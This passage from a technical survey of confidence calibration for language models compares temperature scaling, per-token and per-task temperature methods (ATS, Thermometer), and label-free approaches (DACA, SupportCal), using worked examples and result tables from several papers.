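|---|---|---|---|---|
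| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No | Very low |
| Platt scaling | 2 (two options only) | Not applicable | Yes | Low |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 200 | Yes | Moderate |
| Matrix scaling | 20 | 10,100 | Yes | High with many options |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Yes, with several options | High with little data |

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases as confidence rises, fitted to minimise squared error. For the ten answers in the earlier ECE example, it changes the confidences to 75%, 50% and 50%, the accuracy of each group. It can correct distortions that no single multiplier could, but with so few answers, the steps may just reflect chance.

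Guo and colleagues compared these methods on the image and document classifiers of 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut one network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points. Vector scaling also reached 1.3 and isotonic regression 5.0, but matrix scaling raised ECE to 25.5 because it fitted 10,100 numbers using only 5,000 labelled images. The multipliers that vector scaling learned were nearly equal, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Temperature scaling's advantage was less consistent on text. For film reviews graded on five levels, it reduced ECE from 6.7 to 2.6 points, while isotonic regression reduced it to 1.7. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later work found that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if carefully regularised.

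Researchers soon applied the method to chat models. In *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback usually needed temperatures above 2. They worried that this could make the models' output too random. That concern applies only if a developer also generates text at that temperature, since confidence can be calculated separately from the stored logits.

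### What *The Well-Tempered Classifier* proves

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecasts of binary outcomes were calibrated. He estimated the best multiplier for the log-odds, which is equivalent to 1/T. A value of 1 was consistent with calibration, and a value between 0 and 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much.

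Their main new result is that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes the top answer. If softmax(Wz + b) has the same top option as the original logits z for every possible z, then W must multiply all logits by one common positive number, apart from terms that add the same amount to every logit in a question, which softmax cancels. Any other linear change will change the top answer for some logits. If A's logit rises by 0.1 more than B's, A overtakes B wherever B led by only 0.05. Multiplying only A's logit by 1.1 turns logits of 10 for A and 10.1 for B into 11 and 10.1, so A again overtakes B.

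A more flexible method that never changes the model's answers therefore has to be nonlinear, for example by letting the temperature depend on the question. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers. Keeping every answer is less useful when a model is often wrong, because changing some of its answers might make it more accurate.

Raising T always spreads out a prediction's distribution in a stronger sense than raising its entropy, because the top probability, the sum of the top two, the sum of the top three and so on never increase. Of all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is also the closest to the original, measured by KL divergence from the original. For example, if the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is about 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, which corresponds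 to T ≈ 2.7. Labelled data are still needed to determine how much entropy is appropriate.

These results don't carry over to averages across questions. Suppose option A has a probability of 99.9% on one question and 20% on another, and B is the only other option. A's average probability is 60%. At T = 3 the two probabilities become 91% and 39%, so both predictions are less certain, but A's average rises to 65%. Scaling can therefore make the overall balance between labels more uneven.

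Results proved for one-token answers also need not hold for the probability of a long response. Language models usually apply temperature to each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro give an example in which raising the temperature this way lowers the entropy of the full sequence. The first of two tokens is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. After a 1, the second token is again 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0 it is almost certainly 0. At T = 0.1, the first token is 1 about 60% of the time, which leaves the second token uncertain. Raising T to 0.5 lowers this share to 52%, so more sequences start with 0 and have a predictable second token, and the entropy falls from 1.077 to 1.053. The effect is small, and the example is artificial.

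### Rescaling "Yes" and "No" in causal judgments

Kumar, Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another and checked the answers against six published causal graphs. They calculated confidence from the "Yes" and "No" logits alone, and it was often close to 1 for both right and wrong answers. For the five larger models, average accuracy was 62% and AUROC only 0.582. Their ECE was 0.217, but this version squares the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so the typical difference was roughly 47 points.

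The researchers then rescaled the stored logits of two models over a range of temperatures. Gemma-4-31B's ECE and Brier score improved as the temperature rose, which suggests that its logit gaps had been too wide. Qwen2.5-72B's scores changed less, and its ECE was lower than Gemma's at every temperature. AUROC hardly changed for either model, as expected with two options.

Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. Across the 12 models, models wrongly answered "Yes" for 40.0% of pairs in which one variable affected the other only indirectly and 36.0% of pairs in which the causation ran the other way, compared with 28.2% of other unlinked pairs. Changing the temperature could not correct these mistakes, because the answers stay "Yes" at any temperature.

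Agreement between answers to five differently worded prompts was more informative than logit-based confidence. For the larger models, its AUROC averaged 0.772, although the difference was not statistically significant across only six graphs. Rescaling can correct the size of the probabilities, but here a better signal of correctness seems to lie outside the two logits.

### Combining SFT with a fitted temperature

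Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, tested when a single temperature is enough. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B on five text classification tasks with between 2 and 77 labels. They judged the probabilities by normalised log loss, which is the model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting each label's overall frequency. A value of 1 means the model's probabilities are no better than those frequencies.

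Before any adaptation, Llama scored worse than 1 on four of the five tasks, even though its answers were better than always choosing the most common label. Temperature scaling alone was significantly less effective than a method that fitted one multiplier and a shift for each label. Estienne and colleagues conclude that much of the error came from the model favouring some labels over others, which no temperature can correct. Fitting the multiplier and shifts also improved accuracy by changing some of the model's answers. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, fitting them to 32 examples cut the error rate by about a third.

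SFT on the task improved the answers much more, but it also made the model overconfident. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and continued until the training loss stopped falling. They also tried retraining for the number of steps that had given the lowest held-out loss. This early stopping gave better probabilities on most tasks but usually slightly worse answers. Training past the lowest held-out loss therefore damages calibration, at least on these small datasets.

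Fitting a temperature on the SFT examples does not help, because the model already fits them so closely that the best T is about 1. Permanently reserving some examples for the temperature would leave fewer for SFT. The proposed scheme avoids both problems in three stages:

1. Train a temporary model on 70% of the examples until the training loss stops falling.
2. Fit T to the temporary model's predictions on the other 30%.
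3. Train the final model from the original starting point on all the examples, and divide its logits by the T from stage 2.

The table gives Llama's median normalised log loss with the smallest training sets, which had between 32 and 154 examples.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia | 20 Newsgroups | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.80 | 1.49 | 2.01 | 1.09 | 2.24 |
| Multiplier and shifts, no SFT | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
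| SFT | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| SFT with early stopping | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| SFT and temperature | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The combined method was best or joint best on every task, and it kept the accuracy of full SFT because temperature cannot change answers. It was also best with the largest training sets (512 to 2,464 examples), where it reduced the loss from 0.68 to 0.33 on SST-2 film reviews and from 0.13 to 0.11 on Banking77 customer queries. The overall result was the same for Qwen.

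After SFT, plain temperature scaling gave the best results, and adding shifts or separate multipliers no longer helped. SFT had probably already corrected the preference for certain labels, so the only remaining problem was that the gaps between logits were too wide. The scheme relies on the final model being about as overconfident as the temporary one, even though it is trained on more examples. The results suggest that this is close enough to true on these tasks.

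In every test, the new questions came from the same source as the training examples and used the same prompt. Estienne and colleagues expect the probabilities to get worse if either changes. Experiments with CALM, a fine-tuning method for calibration, showed that a fitted temperature can fail on new domains.

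## Predicting a separate temperature for each token or task

A model might answer two equally large groups of two-option questions with a logit gap of 4 on every question, so that its confidence is always 98.2%, but get 75% of one group right and 95% of the other. Fitting a single temperature, about 2.31, would lower its confidence to 85% on every question. This equals the average accuracy, so the ECE would be zero, but the model would still be 10 points overconfident on the harder group and 10 points underconfident on the easier one. Matching confidence to accuracy in each group would require a temperature of about 3.64 for the harder group and 1.36 for the easier one.

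Using both temperatures lowers the average log loss from 0.423 to 0.380 and raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.70. Since all the logit gaps are the same, choosing between the temperatures 3.64 and 1.36 requires other information about the question. Two methods from 2024 use the model's hidden states for this. Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS) predicts a temperature for each token, and Thermometer predicts one for each task.

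### One scale per token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, designed ATS for chat models that had been through preference alignment. They argue that a single temperature suits running text badly. The tokens that carry facts and answers make up a small part of most responses, so a temperature fitted to whole responses mostly reflects the other tokens. ATS works as follows:

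1. The language model processes the text as usual and produces a last hidden state and a set of logits at each position.
2. A small added network, called the head, takes the hidden states and outputs one number, τ, for each position.
3. ATS multiplies all the logits at that position by e^τ, which is always positive. This is the same as dividing them by a temperature of e^(−τ) before softmax.

In the two-group example, the head would need to output about −1.29 for the harder questions and −0.31 for the easier ones. As with a single temperature, the most likely next token stays the same.

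The head that worked best was a single transformer layer of the kind used in Llama-2-7b-Chat, which can also draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens. It lengthened a forward pass from 1.04 to 1.12 seconds. Xie, Chen and colleagues trained it in about six hours on one GPU, using a general set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They used no questions from the benchmarks on which they later measured calibration.

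### A loss that separates right from wrong

The head's training loss, selective smoothing, depends on whether the model's top token matches the target token y:

L = −(1 − α) log p_y, if the top token is y

L = −(α/V) Σᵢ log pᵢ, if it is not

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the two cases. When the model is right, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with a smaller weight. When it is wrong, the target is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The head can change only the scale of the logits, so the loss always favours a larger scale, and hence higher confidence, when the model is right and a smaller scale, with lower confidence, when it is wrong.

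Plain cross-entropy can raise confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose the wrong token A has a logit of 4, the target B has 3.9, and 100 other tokens have 0. The model gives A a probability of 27% and B 24%. Doubling the logits lowers the cross-entropy because it raises B from 24% to 44%, but it also raises A from 27% to 54%. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain their ablation results on MMLU, where ATS had an ECE of 0.226 with cross-entropy and 0.125 with selective smoothing. Label smoothing, which mixes some of the uniform distribution into every target, gave 0.149.

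However, selective smoothing is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the top token is right in a fraction a of similar contexts and its many rivals have equal logits. The loss is then lowest when confidence is about

(1 − α)a / [(1 − α)a + α(1 − a)]

For an accuracy of 75%, this confidence is 96% at α = 0.1, 75% at α = 0.5 and 67% at α = 0.6, so the developer's choice of α partly determines how far confidence falls. Even α = 0.5 may not match confidence to accuracy when the rivals are unequal. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, but at 0.6 the results on TriviaQA began to worsen. The main results use 0.5, so knowledge of the test benchmarks may have influenced the setting.

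This loss also counts a token as wrong whenever it differs from GPT-4's, even if the answer is still right, as when GPT-4 wrote "large" and the model prefers "big". The head therefore learns where the model's next token tends to differ from GPT-4's, and ATS relies on this being related to where the model gets facts wrong.

### What ATS achieved in 2024

The original tests used models that are now several generations old. For MMLU's multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability of the chosen option among the valid options. For the free-form answers to TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, it was the average token probability of the response. The table gives ECE.

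| Model | Test | Uncalibrated | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
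| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

ATS had a lower ECE than a single temperature in every row, although the gain was slight for Qwen on TriviaQA, where vector scaling did marginally better at 0.252.

The comparison changes both the number of temperatures and the loss, because the single temperature was fitted with cross-entropy. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, going from one temperature to ATS with cross-entropy lowered the ECE from 0.270 to 0.226. Changing the loss to selective smoothing lowered it further to 0.125, so about 70% of the improvement came from the loss. The paper does not report a single temperature fitted with selective smoothing, which would have shown how much the separate temperatures add under the better loss.

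The Brier scores are mixed evidence that ATS made confidence follow correctness. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, ATS lowered the score from 0.313 to 0.227, better than the 0.249 from always forecasting the model's overall accuracy of 47%. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the score from 0.480 to 0.264, but always forecasting 32% would have given 0.218. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, ATS more than halved the ECE but left the Brier score at 0.200, which suggests that confidence became somewhat worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A single temperature lowered that Brier score to 0.185.

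### Tests on newer models

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares ATS with a single temperature on three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the calibration error of semantic confidence, which is the share of ten sampled answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. The error is computed using bins that each hold the same number of answers.

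| Model | Test | Uncalibrated | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Ministral-8B | TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.064 | 0.152 |
| Ministral-8B | Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.155 | 0.315 |

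ATS helped in every case, but a single temperature helped more. The researchers also tested SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. The models were already within about 5 points of perfect calibration there, and neither method improved on that. The single temperature did improve discrimination. When Qwen's uncertainty was the entropy over groups of answers, AUROC on SQuAD rose from 0.569 to 0.780 with one temperature and only to 0.579 with ATS. (A single temperature can change AUROC in this setting because it changes which answers the model samples.)

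Lamb and colleagues think that ATS overfits to filler tokens such as punctuation and common short words. These far outnumber the tokens that carry the answer, so a head with millions of parameters can lower its loss mostly by adjusting their temperatures. They report that ATS often reached a training loss near zero but still did worse on test questions than the single temperature, which had a higher training loss. When the model doesn't rank the correct token first, rescaling can't bring the cross-entropy for that token below ln 2 (about 0.69). An average near zero therefore means that the model already ranked the correct token first in most of the training positions, which fits the explanation. Training the head on answer tokens alone would have been a more direct test.

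The experiment also tested ATS in a different setting from the one it was designed for. Lamb and colleagues fitted every method separately on about 60,000 examples from each dataset, whereas the original ATS head was trained on general instructions and then applied to unfamiliar tasks. Their results are good evidence that one temperature is the better choice when a developer has plenty of labelled data for the task, but they don't show which method transfers better to tasks without such data.

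Research on faster text generation suggests that temperatures for individual tokens are useful in principle but hard to predict. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model accepts or rejects them. Acceptance is more likely when the two models' probabilities are closer. Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, found that draft models were usually less confident than their targets, which included OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Lowering the draft model's temperature increased the number of tokens produced per round by up to about 10%. Choosing the best temperature for each token in hindsight would have gained more, but none of the prediction methods they tried captured this gain well. Predicting temperatures that make confidence match factual accuracy is probably harder, because speculative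 decoding only requires agreement with another model, whose full distribution is available for comparison at each token.

### One temperature per task

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others. People use the same chat model for many tasks, and most of these have no labelled questions on which to fit a temperature. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, therefore train a small network to predict the temperature for a new task from its prompts alone.

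The network takes the language model's hidden state at the end of a prompt and outputs a positive number. Thermometer averages these numbers over the N prompts available for the task:

T = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(hₙ)

where hₙ is the hidden state for prompt n and ψ is the network. It then divides the logits for every question in the task by T. The averaging follows from treating each prompt's number as a noisy reading of one underlying temperature. If each reading has variance ε, the combined estimate has variance ε/N, so the noise nearly disappears with a thousand prompts.

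Training requires labels from other tasks. At each step, the procedure picks one of the training tasks at random, draws a batch of its questions, and computes the average temperature. It then adjusts ψ to lower the log loss on the correct answers. A weak penalty discourages temperatures far from 1. After training, the network can estimate a temperature for an unfamiliar task because it has learned how severe overconfidence was for different kinds of prompt. This works only if the same relationship holds for the new task.

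Shen and colleagues tested this by leaving out one task at a time and training on the rest. They compared Thermometer with a single temperature fitted on the same training tasks and with a temperature fitted on the test task's own labels, which sets a practical limit. For MRQA, a collection of free-form question sets with fixed training and test groups, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated the "Yes" or "No". The table gives average ECE per task.

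| Model and test | Uncalibrated | One shared temperature | Thermometer | Fitted on the task's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench (23 tasks) | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MRQA (6 sets) | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
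| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench (23 tasks) | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Thermometer lowered Llama's ECE on all 57 MMLU subjects. On the more varied BIG-bench tasks, it did about as well as one shared temperature for Llama and clearly better for Google's FLAN-T5-XL. Most of the improvement in log loss came from the shared temperature. For Llama on MMLU, the shared temperature lowered the loss from 1.760 to 1.253, compared with 1.220 for Thermometer and 1.205 for a temperature fitted to each task's own labels. These averages don't show whether confidence separates easy tasks from hard ones any better, because they are calculated from each task separately.

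Shen and colleagues also tried giving each question its own predicted temperature instead of averaging the predictions. Calibration was slightly but consistently worse. Finer adjustment had a drawback here, as it did with ATS in the tests by Lamb and colleagues. The individual predictions are noisy, and averaging removes noise along with any real differences between questions.

### What each method needs and where it should transfer

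| | ATS | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature for | Each token | Each task |
| Training data | General instructions with example responses | Labelled questions from many tasks |
| Needed for a new task | Nothing | A batch of unlabelled prompts |
| Added running time in the original tests | About 8% | About 0.5% |

Both methods need access to the hidden states, so they cannot be used with models available only through an API that returns text or a few probabilities.

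ATS suits an assistant that receives a mixed stream of questions, because it can rescale the logits from the first question onward. Thermometer needs the prompts to be grouped by task. If the two groups in the opening example are separate tasks with recognisably different prompts, Thermometer can assign them temperatures of 3.64 and 1.36. If they are mixed within one task, it gives every question the same temperature, and only a method such as ATS could treat the two groups differently.

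Thermometer should transfer best to tasks that resemble its training tasks in subject and format. Its accuracy improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. A network trained on BIG-bench improved calibration on MMLU, and vice versa. Temperatures predicted with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so a developer may be able to avoid training on the largest model. Fitting an ordinary temperature worked better than Thermometer when more than about 30 labelled questions from the new task were available.

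ATS is trained on a wider range of text than Thermometer, but its training signal is less directly tied to whether an answer is correct. With Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, ATS reached an ECE of 0.125 and Thermometer 0.078, though the figures are only roughly comparable because one paper pools all subjects and the other averages over them. A single temperature fitted on other MMLU subjects reached 0.119, about as good as ATS. For exam questions, a few labelled sets of similar questions seem to improve calibration at least as much as a separate temperature for every token.

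A predicted temperature can also become out of date when people use the model differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7b-chat and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model review and revise their own answers to MMLU questions over several rounds, and ECE tended to rise with each round. They then added calibration based on Thermometer at different points. According to the paper's abstract, recalibrating in every round gave the lowest ECE, but according to its introduction, calibrating once after the last round did. Both schedules calibrate the final answers, whereas a temperature chosen before the revisions is applied to answers that the model has since changed.

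## Setting the temperature without labelled answers

Fitting a temperature requires questions with known answers. These are expensive to obtain in fields such as medicine, where only experts can label the answers and confident mistakes do the most harm. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that a few labels are often not enough. Reusing labels from another set of questions is also risky. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions and tested each temperature on the other sets. ECE was on average 8.9 points higher on those sets than on questions from the set used for fitting.

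Users of a deployed model supply plenty of unlabelled questions, but these don't come with a target for the model's confidence. One possible target is the confidence of the base model from which the post-trained model was made, since base models are often well calibrated when they answer directly.

### DACA

Luo, Wang and colleagues call their method Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). It works in three steps:

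1. Run the base model and the post-trained model on the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions and store their logits for the answer options.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models rank the same option first.
3. Find the temperature T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on those questions.

The loss for each question is

L = −Σᵢ bᵢ log pᵢ(T)

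where bᵢ is the base model's probability for option i and pᵢ(T) is the post-trained model's probability after scaling. This is ordinary cross-entropy with the base model's probabilities in place of a label. Once T is fixed, the developer no longer needs the base model and applies T to every question, including those on which the two models would disagree.

A small example shows why step 2 matters. Suppose there are 100 two-option questions. On every question, the post-trained model has a logit gap of 4 and the base model assigns 70% probability to its own answer. The models agree on 80 questions, where the target for the post-trained model's answer is 70%, and disagree on 20, where the target is 30%. Temperature cannot lower confidence below 50%, so the loss on a disagreement question alone keeps falling as T increases. Over all 100 questions, the loss is lowest when confidence equals the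 average target, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, which requires T ≈ 8.2. Using only the 80 questions where the models agree gives 70% confidence and T ≈ 4.7.

Which temperature is better depends on which model is right when they disagree.

| | Post-trained model usually right | Base model usually right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 80 shared answers | 62 | 56 |
| Base model correct on the other 20 | 8 | 14 |
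| Post-trained model correct on the other 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Base model's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Post-trained model's accuracy | 74% | 62% |
| Confidence fitted on all 100 questions | 62% | 62% |
| Confidence fitted by DACA | 70% | 70% |

The base model is perfectly calibrated in both columns. Post-training usually improves accuracy, so Luo, Wang and colleagues expect something like the first column. There, fitting on all the questions leaves the model 12 points underconfident, while DACA leaves it only 4 points underconfident. In the second column, fitting on all the questions is exactly right, and DACA leaves the model 8 points overconfident. Both models' outputs are the same in the two columns, so the correct temperature can't be determined from those outputs alone.

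### Results on multiple-choice questions

The table compares DACA with a temperature fitted on labels for the same questions. MathQA is a set of multiple-choice maths word problems. All figures are ECE in percentage points.

| Post-trained model | Test | Uncalibrated | DACA | Fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | MMLU | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
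| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MathQA | 30.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MathQA | 15.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

In most rows, DACA did about as well as fitting the temperature with labels, and it sometimes did better. This may be because, on MMLU, the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects using a small validation set. With so few questions, the base model's full distribution is probably a less noisy target than a single correct answer. DACA failed most clearly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

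DACA also worked after different kinds of post-training. For three versions of Llama-3.1-8B tested on MedMCQA, it lowered ECE from 14.9 to 4.6 points after SFT, from 25.1 to 5.4 after SFT and DPO, and from 25.2 to 6.0 after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The uncorrected figures support the earlier evidence from Mistral that DPO harms calibration more than SFT alone.

Closed models have no public base model, so Luo, Wang and colleagues calibrated against much smaller base models from other families. On MedMCQA, this reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, from 21.2 points to 8.0 with Llama-3-8B, 7.8 with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.0 with Gemma-3-12B. DeepSeek-V3's ECE fell similarly, from 20.5 points to about 7. The method still requires the provider to disclose probabilities for the answer options.

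### SupportCal

Dropping every disagreement can discard much of the data. Luo, Lin and colleagues, who developed SupportCal, found that post-trained models disagreed with their base models on a median of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA. When they put disagreement questions back into the fit at full weight, average ECE fell until roughly half of them were included, then rose. This suggests that DACA's temperature is often a little too low and the temperature fitted on all questions too high.

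SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement question a weight between 0 and 1, while questions on which the models agree keep a weight of 1. The weight is the product of two signals:

- Reference support is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer, divided by its probability for its own favourite. If the base model gives these answers 36% and 40%, the support is 0.9. If it gives them 8% and 80%, the support is 0.1.
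- Corroboration is the average of the same ratio over one, two or four other base models of similar size.

SupportCal needs the second signal because a base model that spreads its probability almost evenly over the options gives high support to any answer. SupportCal then finds the temperature that minimises the weighted average of DACA's loss. The other base models affect only the weights, and the target probabilities still come from the model's own base.

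In the 100-question example, the reference support on each disagreement question is 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. With a corroboration of 0.7, the weight is 0.3 and the fitted confidence is about 67%, between DACA's 70% and the 62% from fitting to all the questions. Compared with DACA, this improves calibration if the base model is usually right when the two models disagree, but worsens it if the post-trained model is usually right.

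SupportCal picks the combination of other base models that gives the post-trained model's answers the most support on average. Selecting for agreement in this way also makes the corroboration from those models less independent.

Luo, Lin and colleagues also work out exactly when a finite best temperature exists. Each question has a difference between two averages of the post-trained model's logits, one weighted by the base model's probabilities and one unweighted. The best temperature is finite only if the weighted average of this difference over all questions is positive. This corrects a claim in the DACA paper that a question with K options always pushes T to infinity if the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/K. The claim holds for two options but can fail for four. For example, if the post-trained model's logits are 10, 9.9, 0 and 0 and the base model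 gives the first two options 20% and 80%, the best temperature is about 1.7.

The next table gives average ECE in points. In TweetEval, the model classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral. CAPE, another method that needs no labels, averages a model's predictions over different orderings of the answer options.

| Test | Models | Uncalibrated | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
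| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.9 | 18.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| MathQA | 7 | 26.4 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| TweetEval | 6 | – | – | 16.6 | 15.1 |

SupportCal improved on DACA for nearly every model, but usually only slightly. More than half of the average gain on MathQA came from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, whose ECE fell from 19.8 to 11.3 points. CAPE did better than SupportCal for three of the seven models on MathQA, including Llama-3-8B (1.8 points against 6.1), although CAPE runs the model several times per question. On TweetEval, both DACA and SupportCal left a large error, which may mean the base models are poorly calibrated on this task.

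Corroboration seems to matter mainly because it keeps weighting by reference support from making calibration worse. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, weighting by reference support alone raised ECE from DACA's 6.1 points to 8.4, and adding corroboration brought it back to 6.1.

Luo, Lin and colleagues did not compare SupportCal with a temperature fitted on labels. Figures from the DACA paper cannot be used to make that comparison, because the two studies report different results even for uncorrected models. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on MathQA was 27.7 points in one and 35.8 in the other.

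### When the base model is badly calibrated

A fitted temperature passes on the base model's calibration errors. If the base model in the example gave its answers 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, DACA would also set the post-trained model's confidence to 90%. Using a worse-calibrated base model made little difference for GPT-4o. The three base models had ECEs of 9.5, 7.0 and 4.4 points, a range of about 5 points, but GPT-4o's final ECE varied by only 1 point.

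Free-form questions are a harder test. Tan and colleagues measure confidence in the post-trained model's answer as the average probability the base model assigns to its tokens. This shows how good a reference the base model is without fitting a temperature. The table gives average ECE in points for instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B.

| Test | Model's own confidence | Base model's confidence | Temperature fitted on labels |
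|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 24.2 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| WebQuestions | 39.9 | 18.1 | 7.8 |
| Natural Questions | 48.3 | 26.4 | 8.4 |
| SQuAD | 52.4 | 27.7 | 8.2 |

The base model was a better guide than the post-trained model on every dataset, but it was nearly as good as labels only on TriviaQA. Some of the remaining error may come from averaging over tokens, since predictable words raise the average even when the answer is doubtful. Larger base models were better guides. On TriviaQA, the error fell from 11.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B to 4.4 with the 72-billion-parameter version.

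To apply DACA to open-ended questions, Luo, Wang and colleagues asked "Is this correct?", took the probability of "Yes" as the confidence, and fitted the temperature where both models favoured the same verdict. ECE on TruthfulQA fell for all six models tested, although theory gives little reason to expect base models to be calibrated on that set. It fell from 31.0 to 5.2 points for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 47.2 to 25.4 for Qwen2.5-14B.

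Even the good results here are weaker than they look, because DACA lowered the models' confidence without making it useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Always stating 50% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. After DACA, every model scored worse on both measures, and the best, Qwen2.5-32B, had 0.252 and 0.698.

### When the base model is much less accurate

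Luo, Wang and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated base model is an imperfect reference if the post-trained model is more accurate. If the post-trained model matched the base model's confidence exactly, its average confidence would fall short of its accuracy by the difference between the two models' accuracies. For example, if the base model were right 50% of the time and the post-trained model 80%, the post-trained model would be about 30 points underconfident. DACA avoids part of this error by ignoring questions on which the two models disagree, but this leaves fewer questions, and they are probably easier than average.

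Reasoning models make the problem worse, because they may reach answers that the base model could not have predicted. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested this in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They read the base model's probabilities for the reasoning model's output directly, whereas DACA fits a temperature.

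For the final answer alone, every model's average AUROC was close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.51. When the researchers included the reasoning, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong responses tended to receive higher probabilities than right ones. On GSM8K, the reasoning models were right about 91% of the time, but the base models' answer probabilities had a calibration error of about 81 points, measured with a version of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps. To produce an error that large, the base models must have given the answers very low probabilities, even though most were correct.

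### When no base model is available

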